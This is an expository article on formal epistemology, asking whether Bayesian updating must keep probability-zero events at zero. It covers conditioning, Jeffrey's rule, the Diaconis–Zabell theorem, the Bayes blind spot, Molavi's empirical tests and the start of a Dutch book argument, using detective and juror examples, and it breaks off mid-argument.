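# Absolute continuity in belief change: must what was ruled out before the evidence stay ruled out after it?

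## What does the constraint say, and why does Bayes' rule obey it?

In statistics, economics and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief), Bayesian updating is the standard account of how a person should revise probabilities when evidence comes in. It implies that an event given probability zero beforehand still has probability zero afterwards, whatever the evidence was. Mathematicians say that the later probabilities are *absolutely continuous* with respect to the earlier ones. In many applications nobody notices this property, because everything that happens had some positive probability to begin with. It matters when people are certain and wrong, as when a player in a game is sure that no opponent would ever make a certain move and then sees an opponent make it. Bayes' rule then gives her no new probabilities. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways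 of relaxing the constraint for such cases, and they disagree about whether a rational person should ever need them.

### Conditioning

A model of belief begins with a list of *states*, the ways the world might be, exactly one of which is true. An *event* is a set of states, and it occurs when the true state belongs to it. A person assigns events probabilities from 0 to 1. The event containing every state gets 1, and when two events cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. So part of an event is never more probable than the whole event. When there are finitely many states, each state can be given a probability, and an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its states.

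*Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) uses the case of four defendants, one of whom is a thief, and a court that hears evidence about the thief's handedness. Suppose Adams and Brown are left-handed and Clark and Drew are right-handed. Before any evidence arrives, a detective gives Adams probability 0.6, Brown 0.2, Clark 0.2 and Drew 0, because she regards Drew's alibi as beyond question. These numbers are her *prior*. "It was Drew" is a *null event*, meaning an event with probability zero. The states with positive probability (Adams, Brown and Clark) make up the *support* of her prior.

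Now she learns for certain that the thief is left-handed. *Conditioning*, which is updating by Bayes' rule, takes her from the prior P to a *posterior* Q by the formula

Q(A) = P(A and E) / P(E),

where E is what she learned and A is any event. Here E contains Adams and Brown and has prior probability 0.8. So Adams rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, Brown rises to 0.25, and Clark falls to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the calculation into two steps, zeroing and rescaling. The detective first sets every state incompatible with the evidence to zero, and then multiplies what is left by a common factor (here 1.25) so that the total is 1 again. Adams was three times as likely as Brown before and is three times as likely after, which seems right, since the evidence is true in both states and gives no reason to favour either.

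The formula requires that P(E) be greater than zero. If E is *null evidence*, with prior probability zero, the right-hand side becomes 0/0.

### The constraint and its proof

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online course in quantitative economics, gives the usual definition. One probability measure is absolutely continuous with respect to another if every event that is null under the second is null under the first. Applied to belief change, with the posterior in first place and the prior in second, the constraint is:

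if P(A) = 0, then Q(A) = 0, for every event A.

Conditioning on evidence of positive probability satisfies the constraint. "A and E" is part of A, so if P(A) = 0, then P(A and E) = 0, and Q(A) = 0/P(E) = 0. Zeroing only lowers probabilities and rescaling only multiplies them, so neither step can raise Drew's probability from zero. On a finite list of states, the support of the posterior always lies inside the support of the prior.

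The economist Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, makes this the first of two conditions that together characterise Bayesian updating. The second concerns the ratios between probabilities. Equivalently, the constraint says that conditioning never removes a certainty. If the detective is certain of something, its negation is null and stays null, so she remains certain.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the difference between zero and a very small probability matters. General relativity entails that the Sun deflects light, and in 1919 Eddington's eclipse expeditions observed the deflection, to the surprise of most physicists. Suppose a physicist had given the theory probability 0.01 and the deflection 0.02. Since the theory entails the deflection, conditioning on it raises her probability for the theory from 0.01 to 0.01/0.02, or one half. A colleague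 who had given the theory probability zero would stay at zero, however many more eclipses showed the same deflection.

### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Conditioning treats evidence as something the person now knows for sure, so one might suspect that the constraint is an artefact of that treatment. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought observation rarely makes any proposition certain. Diaconis and Zabell give the example of a radio listener who knows that either Olivier or Gielgud is about to read Shakespeare. She hears the voice and thinks it fairly likely, but not certain, that it is Olivier's. They write that insisting she must have conditioned on some list of vocal features would be "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process".

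*Jeffrey's rule* covers such cases. It starts from a partition, a set of events E₁, …, Eₙ of which exactly one is true (here, Olivier or Gielgud). Experience moves the probabilities of these cells to new values Q(E₁), …, Q(Eₙ), and the rule carries the change through to every other event:

Q(A) = P(A | E₁) Q(E₁) + … + P(A | Eₙ) Q(Eₙ).

P(A | E), the probability of A given E, is P(A and E)/P(E). Jeffrey's rule is appropriate only if the experience shifts probability between the cells and leaves the probabilities conditional on each cell unchanged. Diaconis and Zabell (1983), in *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule*, point out that this can fail even for the radio listener, since she might also learn something about the date of the recording from its sound quality. If the only cells are E and its negation, and the probability of E rises to 1, Jeffrey's rule reduces to conditioning.

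Suppose the detective has only a blurred video, which raises her probability for a left-handed thief from 0.8 to 0.9. Within the left-handed cell, Adams and Brown keep their shares of three quarters and one quarter, so they get 0.675 and 0.225. The right-handed cell gets the remaining 0.1, which all goes to Clark, leaving Drew with 0. The same holds for any A with P(A) = 0. P(A | Eᵢ) is then 0 for every cell, so A's new probability, which is a weighted sum of these terms, is 0 whatever the weights.

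The detective also cannot avoid this by giving "it was Drew" its own cell and assigning it, say, 0.3. Jeffrey's rule would then require probabilities conditional on an event with prior probability zero, which the ratio formula leaves undefined. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025) states explicitly that the rule is defined only where the prior gives every observable outcome positive probability. So the constraint holds even when the evidence is uncertain. Uncertain evidence does change the result for Clark, whose probability drops to zero under conditioning but is 0.1 under Jeffrey's rule.

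### Four cases, one of them forbidden

An event can be possible or null before the evidence, and possible or null after it. When the detective conditions on the thief's being left-handed, the suspects fall into the four cases like this:

| | Possible after | Null after |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible before** | Adams, Brown | Clark |
| **Null before** | nobody (forbidden) | Drew |

Piermont calls an event in Clark's position *discarded*, meaning that the person considered it possible and the evidence contradicted it. Discarding events is an ordinary part of learning, and the constraint allows it. The constraint requires only that the lower left cell stay empty.

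The constraint therefore runs one way. If it ran both ways, prior and posterior would be *mutually* absolutely continuous, which QuantEcon describes as agreeing on which events are possible. Under conditioning, they agree only if the evidence had prior probability 1, in which case the posterior equals the prior. If the evidence had a lower prior probability, its negation was possible before and has probability 0 afterwards. Conditioning therefore rules something out whenever it changes a person's beliefs, whereas under Jeffrey's rule she can change her mind without ruling anything out, as the detective did with the video.

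People do sometimes give positive probability to something they had ruled out, most plainly when they forget. In a case of William Talbott's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill is certain one evening in March 1989 that he is having spaghetti for dinner. A year later he has no idea what he ate, so his probability that it was not spaghetti has risen from zero to something positive. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, the same thing happens without any actual forgetting. Guardians toss a coin to decide whether a traveller will reach Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, and she knows that if she goes by sea they will replace her memory with one of the mountains. The coin sends her by the mountains, and on the way she is certain of it. Once she arrives, she realises that she would remember mountains either way, and her probability for the sea route jumps from zero to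 one half. It is hard to call her unreasonable, but she has lost access to evidence she once had, and conditioning is a rule for gaining evidence. The case therefore limits the rule's scope more than it refutes the constraint within that scope.

### Ruled out before, ruled out after

After the first round, Clark and Drew both have probability zero, and the posterior does not distinguish between them. The detective ruled out Drew *ex ante*, before she had looked at any evidence, and Clark *ex post*, because of the evidence. In that round, the constraint applies only to Drew. In the next round, the old posterior serves as the new prior, so the constraint applies to Clark too, because he now starts at zero as Drew did in the first.

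Let a reliable witness report that the thief was short, which is true only of Brown and Clark. Conditioning the posterior on this makes Brown certain and leaves Clark at zero. Had the detective heard the witness first, Brown and Clark would have come out level at one half each, and the evidence about handedness would then have removed Clark. The end result is the same, since the order in which one conditions on several pieces of evidence makes no difference, as Diaconis and Zabell note. (Under Jeffrey's rule it can.)

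Now suppose the laboratory admits it examined the wrong glove, and the thief turns out to be right-handed. On the detective's original prior, this news had probability 0.2 and would have settled the case against Clark. On her current probabilities it has probability 0, so the formula returns 0/0. A sensible detective would go back to her original numbers and start again, but that means withdrawing evidence, and conditioning has no step for doing so.

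The philosopher Hansson (2023), in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision*, calls this the accumulation problem. Over a series of updates, a person accumulates propositions with probability 1 and can never lower any of them. Hansson considers this highly implausible as a description of how beliefs change, because people, including scientists, fully accept many claims that are only certain enough for the purpose at hand. The example suggests that the problem comes from treating fallible evidence as certain, which made Clark's exclusion permanent. If the detective had treated the handedness evidence as uncertain, like the video, Clark's probability would have stayed at 0.1 until the correction raised it to 1. Drew's probability was zero from the start, so it would have stayed there however uncertain the later evidence was.

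### Kinds of "impossible"

So far, "impossible" has meant "has probability zero". The word has at least three other meanings in this literature, and arguments about the constraint often go wrong because they switch between meanings.

A *logical impossibility* is an event that contains no states, such as the thief both being and not being Adams. The rules of probability give it probability zero before and after any evidence, and nobody objects to this. If logical impossibilities were the only null events, the constraint would be trivial.

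Drew's guilt is different, because the detective's list includes a state in which Drew did it, and she gives that state probability zero. People can also assign zero without a conviction like hers about the alibi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who spreads her probability evenly over all the possible biases of a coin, from 0 to 1, so that any interval of biases gets a probability equal to its length. The hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair corresponds to a single point, which has length zero, so she gives it probability zero even though she has no particular reason to reject it. This seems coherent, although some philosophers advise assigning zero only to contradictions.

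Economists often prefer to start from choices. Leonard Savage, who derived a person's probabilities from her preferences between acts, called an event null if her preferences never depend on what the acts would yield if it occurred. Given Savage's other axioms, these *Savage-null* events are exactly the ones with probability zero. Without those axioms, a Savage-null event can have positive probability. Someone who cares nothing about money after his death will be indifferent between bets that pay only if he dies tomorrow, even if he thinks it quite possible that he will. *Inertial Updating* (2023) shows that dynamic consistency, an axiom tying choices after the evidence to choices before it, leads (with the usual background axioms) to Bayes' rule for every non-null event but, like the ratio formula, places no restriction on beliefs after a null one.

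Finally, there may have been a lodger in the house, Evans, whom nobody mentioned. The detective has given Evans no probability, not even zero, because no state on her list has Evans in it. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesiansim* describes the difference between having probability zero and having no probability as one between lacking information and lacking the conception. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) gives a simple test for it. If someone asks the detective, "Have you considered that it might be Drew?", her beliefs should not change, because the question contains no information and she is already certain that it was not Drew. If someone asks her the same question about Evans, she may reasonably revise everything. She also treats the negations differently, since she is certain that it was not Drew but has no opinion on whether it was not Evans. *A partial-state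 space model of unawareness* (2024) adopts the principle that a person is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation.

Even careful writers conflate the two. At the end of their 1983 report, Diaconis and Zabell discuss the problem of new data that make people consider outcomes "previously thought impossible or unimportant", a phrase that covers both Drew and Evans. The constraint applies only to Drew, because the detective does not raise anything from zero if she ends up giving Evans a probability of 0.3.

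## Which changes of belief could have come from learning something?

Conditioning never raises a probability from zero. Diaconis and Zabell proved a converse in 1982 for a finite list of states. If someone's probabilities change and none of them rises from zero, she could have got there by conditioning, so long as what she learned need not have been one of the events she had in mind. The ban on raising a probability from zero is therefore the only constraint that conditioning places on a single change of belief. This constraint is very weak, which matters to anyone who hopes to tell from people's beliefs whether they are Bayesians.

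### Evidence that one cannot name

Suppose a police sergeant has three suspects for a burglary, Green, Hall and Irwin, and gives each of them probability 1/3. After interviewing them, he gives Green 1/2, Hall 1/3 and Irwin 1/6. When a colleague asks what changed his mind, he can only say it was something in the way they answered.

He did not condition on any event in his own model, whose only states are the three suspects. Conditioning there would have meant clearing at least one of them, and he has cleared nobody. But "the interviews go the way they did" can be an event in a larger model, one that covers both who is guilty and how the interviews go. Suppose the interviews were certain to go that way if Green was guilty, and had a chance of 2/3 if Hall was and 1/3 if Irwin was. Bayes' rule then gives exactly his new numbers:

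| | Prior | Chance of such interviews if he is guilty | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Green** | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **Hall** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| **Irwin** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/6 |

The products add up to 2/3, the prior probability that the interviews would go that way. Dividing each product by 2/3 gives the last column.

These likelihoods were calculated from the prior and posterior alone, without considering how guilty people behave in interviews. The ratios of posterior to prior are 3/2 for Green, 1 for Hall and 1/2 for Irwin, and dividing all three by the largest gives 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The same method works for any prior and posterior, unless a state's probability has risen from zero, or there are infinitely many states and the ratios grow without limit. In both cases there is no largest ratio to divide by.

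### The Diaconis–Zabell theorem

Let P be the prior and Q the posterior on a finite or countable list of states. Diaconis and Zabell say that Q can be obtained from P by conditioning if there is a richer model, with a prior R of its own, in which two things hold. Each old state s corresponds to an event whose probability under R is P(s). And there is some evidence E, with R(E) greater than zero, such that conditioning R on E gives the event for s the probability Q(s). They proved that such a model exists exactly when there is a fixed number c such that

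Q(s) ≤ c × P(s), for every state s.

Summing the inequality over the states in an event gives the same inequality for the event. This condition is called *uniform absolute continuity*, and it implies the constraint because c times zero is zero.

To prove one direction, suppose the richer model exists. The event for s has probability P(s), and its overlap with E has probability R(E) × Q(s). The overlap cannot be more probable than the whole event, so R(E) × Q(s) ≤ P(s), and c = 1/R(E) satisfies the inequality.

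For the other direction, suppose the inequality holds for some c. The number c cannot be below 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. If c is exactly 1, then Q equals P and nothing needs explaining. If c is larger, define

Q′(s) = (c × P(s) − Q(s)) / (c − 1).

The inequality keeps these numbers from being negative, and they add up to 1, so Q′ is also a set of probabilities. Rearranging gives

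P(s) = (1/c) × Q(s) + (1 − 1/c) × Q′(s).

We now make two copies of each state s, one in which E occurs and one in which it does not. We give the copy with E probability (1/c) × Q(s) and the copy without E probability (1 − 1/c) × Q′(s). Together the two copies have probability P(s), as required. E has probability 1/c, and conditioning on E gives Q.

For the sergeant, c can be 3/2, and Q′ is then (0, 1/3, 2/3). On this reconstruction, he would have cleared Green and come to suspect Irwin if the interviews had gone otherwise. Other reconstructions fit equally well. With c = 3, for example, the evidence has prior probability 1/3, and its absence would have left him at (1/4, 1/3, 5/12). The prior probability of the evidence can be at most 1/c, where c is the smallest value that works. The physicist who went from 0.01 to one half on general relativity multiplied its probability by 50, so she had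 given whatever she learned a probability of at most 0.02, which is exactly the probability she had given the deflection of light.

When there are finitely many states, absolute continuity is enough for a change of belief to be modelled as conditioning. If every state with zero prior probability keeps probability zero, the largest ratio of posterior to prior among the remaining states serves as c. So if someone starts by giving every state positive probability, any change in her probabilities can be modelled as conditioning, even if she made it for no reason.

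Diaconis and Zabell give a practical example of evidence from outside the model. Someone is considering the next three uses of a new surgical procedure and has assigned probabilities to the eight possible patterns of success and failure. A colleague then reports that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. The report is clearly relevant, but it is not an event in the model, which contains only the next three operations. One response is to set the report aside temporarily, assign probabilities in a model large enough to include the other hospital, and then condition on the report. Diaconis and Zabell call this retrospective conditioning and warn that it can be extremely hard to do. They also don't think it is simpler in principle than choosing new probabilities from scratch, because it requires a probability for each event A together with the report.

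The theorem guarantees that a suitable larger model exists, but not that the person has it in her head. Still, the larger model may sometimes describe something real. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) mentions the philosopher Brian Skyrms's idea of an automaton whose probabilities shift in ways that match no event its engineer can identify. The automaton is conditioning all along at the level of its machine language, which the engineer cannot see. The radio listener who thinks she recognises Olivier's voice might be like that, if she conditions on features of the sound without being conscious of them.

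### Infinitely many states

On an infinite list, the constraint can hold while uniform absolute continuity fails. In an example of Piermont's, the prior gives probability 1/2 to the number 0 and 3⁻ⁿ to each number n from 1 upwards. The posterior gives 0 no probability and gives 2⁻ⁿ to each n from 1 upwards. No number has risen from zero probability, so the constraint holds. But if the change came from conditioning on evidence with prior probability e, then e × 2⁻ⁿ cannot exceed 3⁻ⁿ, so e is at most (2/3)ⁿ for every n. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no positive e satisfies it, and only evidence with prior probability zero could have produced this posterior. Piermont therefore adds a condition for countable spaces, that the ratio of prior to posterior stay above some positive number. This is equivalent to uniform absolute continuity, which keeps the ratio of posterior to prior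 below some finite number.

Diaconis and Zabell make the same point with two distributions on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In a geometric distribution, each probability is a fixed fraction of the one before. In a Poisson distribution, that fraction shrinks towards zero, so large numbers become improbable much faster. Conditioning can take someone from a geometric prior to any Poisson posterior, but it cannot take someone from a Poisson prior to any geometric posterior. Both distributions give every number positive probability, so neither change would violate the constraint. But to move from Poisson to geometric, she would have to multiply the probabilities of larger and larger numbers by factors that grow without limit, and there is a maximum factor by which conditioning on any one piece of evidence can multiply a probability. Splitting the evidence across several updates does not help,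 because if one update multiplies no probability by more than c, and the next multiplies none by more than d, the two together multiply none by more than c × d.

When the states form a continuum, the matching condition is that the posterior has a bounded density relative to the prior.

### The Bayes blind spot

The sergeant's position is very different if he can use only the events he started with. Jeffrey's rule allows for evidence that, like his interviews, makes nothing certain. It multiplies the probability of every state in a cell by the same factor, so two suspects who share a cell must have the same ratio of posterior to prior. His ratios are 3/2, 1 and 1/2, so no two of his suspects can share a cell.

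The table shows what happens if they do. In each row, someone gives him the right new probabilities for the cells of a coarser partition, and he works out the rest by Jeffrey's rule.

| Cells | New probabilities of the cells | Result for Green, Hall, Irwin |
|---|---|---|
| Green or Hall; Irwin | 5/6; 1/6 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 |
| Green or Irwin; Hall | 2/3; 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Green; Hall or Irwin | 1/2; 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

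None of these is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and in the middle row his probabilities have not changed. He can reach that distribution only with the partition that puts each suspect in a separate cell. He then has to supply all three new probabilities himself, so Jeffrey's rule determines none of them. Shattuck and Wagner (2022), in *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot*, describe this as total reassessment and exclude it for that reason.

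Many natural changes of belief fit a coarser partition. Diaconis and Zabell quote a problem that the mathematician Whitworth published in 1901, in which news favours one of three runners in a race. The news reduces the chance that this runner loses in the ratio 18 to 11, and Whitworth reduces each rival's chance of winning in the same ratio, so the two rivals share a cell. In general, grouping states whose probabilities change in the same ratio gives the coarsest partition on which Jeffrey's rule reproduces the change.

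Rédei and Gyenis (2019), in *Having a look at the Bayes Blind Spot*, study a person's *Bayes blind spot*, the set of posteriors that satisfy the constraint but that she cannot reach from her prior by a single update, whatever evidence she has about the events in her model. If her prior gives every state positive probability, a posterior lies in the blind spot exactly when no two states have the same ratio of posterior to prior probability, as in the sergeant's case.

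Rédei and Gyenis showed that on a finite list of states the blind spot is very large by three mathematical standards. It has as many members as the set of all probability distributions, it has the same measure (a generalization of length and area), and it is of *second category*, which means that it is not a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. With three suspects, for example, every possible posterior is a point in a triangle. The points at which Green and Hall have equal ratios form a line across the triangle, and each of the other two pairs has a line too. The blind spot is everything off those three lines, and because lines have no area, it has the same area as the whole triangle. A posterior chosen at random from the triangle would therefore lie in the sergeant's blind spot with probability 1.

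Shattuck and Wagner asked whether the blind spot would be smaller on infinite lists, since they allow many more partitions. On a countably infinite list, the blind spot still has as many members as the set of all distributions and is still of second category. There is no obvious measure to use on such a list, so they built one by drawing the first state's probability at random from between 0 and 1, drawing the second from whatever remains, and continuing down the list. A distribution drawn this way lies in the blind spot with probability 1. The same results hold for the set of posteriors that lie in the blind spots of countably many priors at once, so keeping a long list of priors to choose from would not solve the problem. They conjecture that the problem may be due as much to Bayesian learning itself as to the choice of prior.

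They found one difference between finite and infinite lists. On a finite list, every posterior close enough to one in the blind spot is also in the blind spot. On an infinite list, there is always a reachable posterior as close as one likes, because one can adjust some tiny probabilities far down the list until two ratios match. But the partition that reaches this nearby posterior may group only two states together and leave every other state in its own cell, so the person still has to supply nearly all of the new probabilities directly.

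How much the blind spot should worry a Bayesian depends on how seriously one takes the restriction to a single update in the original model. The sergeant can reach his posterior with two updates. He first lowers Irwin to 1/5, which leaves Green and Hall with 2/5 each. He then raises Green to 1/2, and Hall and Irwin share the other half in the ratio two to one, which gives (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). This route is strange, because Irwin's intermediate probability of 1/5 is neither his initial probability nor his final one. The Diaconis–Zabell construction is more direct. It reaches the posterior with a single piece of evidence, though that evidence is not an event in the sergeant's original model. The blind spot is best understood as a limit on what a person can learn in terms of the events she already has, and it gives no reason to think that the changes of belief inside it are irrational.

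### Good decisions that partial information cannot reach

A person who cannot reach certain probabilities may also be unable to reach some good decisions. Gyenis, Rédei and Wroński (2026), in *Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space*, proved that such decisions exist whenever the objective probabilities lie in her blind spot.

Suppose that (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) are the objective probabilities, perhaps because they match how often people in the three suspects' positions turn out to be guilty. The sergeant still gives each suspect 1/3. He then learns part of the truth, namely the objective probabilities of the cells in some coarser partition, and updates by Jeffrey's rule. His new probabilities are one of the three rows of the table above. Someone offers him a bet that wins £7 if Green is guilty, loses £3 if Hall is and loses £13 if Irwin is.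 By the objective probabilities, the bet is worth a third of a pound on average, so he ought to take it. But he values it at minus half a pound if his new probabilities are (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) or (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and at minus three pounds if they are 1/3 each, so he turns it down whichever part of the truth he learns.

Gyenis and colleagues call such a decision *conditionally inaccessible*. They construct one by giving each state a score, the logarithm of the ratio of its objective probability to its prior probability. When the ratios all differ, the expected score is strictly higher under the objective probabilities than under any partly informed ones. Subtracting a threshold in this gap from every score gives a bet that is worth taking but looks bad after every partial update. (The sergeant's bet comes from the simpler scores 1, 0 and −1. Their expected value is 1/3 under the objective probabilities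 and at most 1/4 under the partly informed ones, so a threshold of 0.3 lies in the gap, and multiplying by ten gives £7, −£3 and −£13.) Since the blind spot is so large, and any threshold in the gap works, there are uncountably many of these decisions for each prior on three or more states.

Gyenis and colleagues conclude that the problem is robust and substantial. It is common, but the theorem sets no lower limit on how much is at stake. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the threshold must lie between 1/4 and 1/3, so the sergeant gives up less than 1/12 in expectation by refusing a bet of that size.

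They also proved that when every coarser partition leads someone to refuse a good bet, she would have refused it with no information at all. They describe this as showing that an informed decision cannot be worse than a less informed one, but the theorem covers only bets that she gets wrong under every partition. A single true report can still make a decision worse. Suppose a bet wins £3 if Green or Irwin is guilty and loses £5 if Hall is. Its expected value is a third of a pound under both the sergeant's prior and the objective probabilities. If he is told, correctly, that Irwin's probability is 1/6, he moves to (5/12, 5/12, 1/6), values the bet at minus a third of a pound and refuses it.

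### All the posteriors a person might have reached

The Diaconis–Zabell theorem is lenient because it looks only at the posterior that the sergeant in fact reached. Anyone who wants to show that he conditioned is free to make up what he would have believed if the interviews had gone differently. Huttegger removes that freedom by considering the whole set of posteriors P₁, …, Pₙ to which a person might move. In some richer model they all come from conditioning on the cells of one partition exactly when the prior is a weighted average of them,

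P(s) = b₁ × P₁(s) + … + bₙ × Pₙ(s), for every state s,

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. Each weight is the prior probability of the corresponding piece of evidence. (The averaging condition is a general form of what philosophers call the reflection principle, which some of them offer as a reason for obeying the constraint.)

The proof extends the earlier one. If there is such a partition, each state's prior probability is the average of its probabilities given each cell, weighted by the cells' probabilities. To prove the converse, we make n copies of every state, one for each possible posterior, and give the copy of s that belongs to Pᵢ the probability bᵢ × Pᵢ(s).

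Suppose the sergeant would have ended up at (0, 1/3, 2/3) if the interviews had gone differently. Averaging the two posteriors with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 gives his prior, so he passes. Suppose instead that his only alternative was (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). Each posterior satisfies the constraint and could have come from conditioning, but the two together could not have, because he was going to raise Green from 1/3 to 1/2 however the interviews went, and no weighted average of 1/2 and 1/2 is 1/3.

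The averaging condition implies the constraint for every posterior with a positive weight, because P(s) is never less than bᵢ × Pᵢ(s). The theorem doesn't restrict a posterior with weight zero, because the evidence that leads to it is null. Such a posterior can even raise a state's probability from zero.

Huttegger applies the same idea to two people. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational players who disagree do so because they have different information, which implies that their beliefs come from a common prior. Two people's possible posteriors could have a common prior exactly when some weighted average of one person's posteriors equals a weighted average of the other's. Suppose one juror will end up giving the defendant's guilt a probability of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on what she hears, and another will end up at 0.2 or 0.4. The first juror's averages lie between 0.6 and 0.7 and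 the second's between 0.2 and 0.4, so they have no common prior. At even odds, the first will bet on guilt and the second against it, whatever either hears. If the second juror's possible posteriors were instead 0.2 and 0.65, a common prior of 0.62 would fit both jurors. No bet would then be certain to attract them to opposite sides. Huttegger adapts this result from the game theorist Dov Samet.

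The two sets of beliefs can also belong to one person at different times. When the laboratory admitted its mistake, the detective went from excluding Clark to being certain of his guilt, a change that conditioning could not produce. Yet both opinions could have come from her original prior, in which Clark had probability 0.2, and c = 5 is large enough for both. Huttegger connects this with a view, developed by Timothy Williamson and Sarah Moss, that a person's beliefs should fit an underlying prior and her present evidence, but need not fit what she believed yesterday. If they are right, the constraint applies between the underlying prior and each later set of beliefs. Clark's probability can then rise again after falling to zero, but Drew's must stay at zero because it was zero in the prior.

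Passing these tests does not make a change of belief reasonable. In an example that Huttegger adapts from Kevin Dorst and colleagues, a person will end up with one of two posteriors, and whichever she has, she will be 90 per cent confident that she has the other. A prior that gives each possibility one half is the average of the two posteriors, so there is a richer model in which she conditions. Yet she will be badly wrong about her own beliefs either way. The sergeant would also pass if a drug left him at (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) two times in three and at (0, 1/3, 2/3) otherwise, regardless of who is guilty. The evidence in the richer model may correspond to nothing the person could have noticed. For this reason Huttegger regards the existence of such a model as, at best, a necessary condition for rational learning.

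### What an observer can test

An observer of other people's beliefs usually sees only what they believed before and after the evidence, and has to guess what they would have believed on different evidence. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, asks what the observer can conclude when her task is made as easy as possible. She observes a very large population whose members have the same prior and update in the same way. The true state is fixed, and each person receives an independent private signal about it. The observer sees everyone's beliefs exactly.

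Molavi counts a population as Bayesian if its members could have had joint probabilities for states and signals that meet three conditions. The probabilities must agree with the observed prior. They must not neglect signals that people receive, which means that the true distribution of signals must be uniformly absolutely continuous with respect to the expected one. Finally, applying Bayes' rule to them must give the observed posteriors. Such probabilities exist exactly when the average posterior is uniformly absolutely continuous with respect to the prior. With finitely many states, this is the constraint applied to the average posterior, which must give zero probability to any state the prior ruled out. So if the prior gives every state positive probability, no pattern of posteriors can show that the population is not Bayesian.

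Suppose a large number of jurors start at (0.5, 0.5) between guilt and innocence, and every one of them moves to (0.9, 0.1). Molavi's proof shows how to give a Bayesian explanation of this shift, even though it looks like prejudice. The proof adds a signal that nobody ever receives. Here the largest ratio of posterior to prior is 0.9/0.5, so c is 1.8. We can assume each juror believed she had a 1/1.8, or 5/9, chance of hearing the sort of evidence she did hear, and a 4/9 chance of hearing something that would have proved the defendant innocent. Before the trial, her expected probability of guilt was then 5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0 = 0.5, which matches her prior. None of the jurors heard any proof of innocence, so they were badly wrong about what evidence to expect, but this is consistent with Bayes' rule. Diaconis and Zabell used the same construction, with the sergeant's posterior in place of the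 average posterior and the interviews that went otherwise in place of the unheard proof of innocence.

Economists have used stricter tests, and the jurors fail both of the ones that Molavi examines. Aumann and Maschler, and later Kamenica and Gentzkow, require the average posterior to equal the prior. The jurors' average is 0.9 and their prior is 0.5. Shmaya and Yariv require only that the prior lie strictly inside the range of weighted averages of the observed posteriors. The jurors have only one posterior, so its only average is 0.9 again. Some other populations separate the tests:

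| Prior for guilt | Posteriors for guilt | Kamenica–Gentzkow | Shmaya–Yariv | Molavi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.5 | 99% at 0.9, 1% at 0.1 | fail | pass | pass |
| 0.5 | everyone at 0.9 | fail | fail | pass |
| 1 | everyone at 0.9 | fail | fail | fail |

Molavi shows that each stricter test depends on an added assumption about what people expect. Kamenica and Gentzkow's test assumes that people are right about how often each signal occurs. In the second row, the jurors may have thought the two kinds of evidence equally likely, when in fact 99 per cent of them were going to hear the incriminating kind. That mistake would explain their beliefs, but the test assumes that people don't make it. Shmaya and Yariv's test allows people to be wrong about frequencies, and assumes only that the signals they think possible are the ones that really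 are. This still excludes the explanation for the third row, which depends on a signal that never occurs. In the last row, the jurors were certain of guilt and then came to doubt it, which violates the constraint whatever signals they expected.

The strictest test rests on a demanding assumption. All the jurors face the same defendant, and if she is guilty, good evidence will tend to move most of them towards believing that she is. Over many trials, with guilty and innocent defendants in the expected proportions, the average posterior would equal the prior. There is no reason to expect this in a single trial, so a population of excellent Bayesians could easily fail the test.

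Molavi's own test is so lenient only because the observer doesn't know what people expected to hear. Molavi therefore concludes that almost any non-Bayesian way of updating looks, from outside, like Bayes' rule applied by people with mistaken expectations about signals. Bayes' rule gives no instructions after a signal people had ruled out, so any belief could follow one, but the requirement that people not neglect the signals they receive is there to exclude such cases.

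An observer can learn more by asking people in advance what they expect to believe later. Molavi mentions work by Bohren and Hauser, who add these forecasts to the data. If the jurors were Bayesians, each must have thought before the trial that she might end up below 0.5. If they all said beforehand that they would end up at 0.9 whatever they heard, their prior of 0.5 could not be an average of the posteriors they expected, and the Bayesian explanation of their verdict would fail.

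## Why should a rational person obey the constraint?

The detective is waiting for a laboratory to report whether a fibre caught on a broken window is wool or cotton, and she gives each a probability of 1/2. She still gives Drew probability zero because of the alibi. But Drew always wears wool, and she intends to raise Drew's probability to 0.2 if the fibre is wool, which would break the constraint. Philosophers and economists have offered four arguments against plans like hers, based on betting, consistent choice, what she expects to believe, and keeping changes of belief small. All four fail when the evidence itself had probability zero.

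### A certain loss

Rescorla (2022), in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, traces the best-known argument to the philosopher David Lewis, who proved the underlying theorem in 1972 and let Paul Teller publish it the next year. The argument concerns a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. Lewis assumed that she will buy or sell a bet at any price she considers fair. Her fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if some event occurs is her probability for that event, in pounds.

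Before the report arrives, a bookmaker asks the detective for a ticket that pays him £1 if Drew is guilty. She thinks the ticket is worthless, so she gives it to him for free. She also pays him 10p for a ticket that pays her 20p if the fibre is wool, which is a fair price if wool has probability 1/2. If the fibre turns out to be wool, she buys the Drew ticket back for 20p, its fair price now that Drew has probability 0.2. If it is cotton, they make no more trades.

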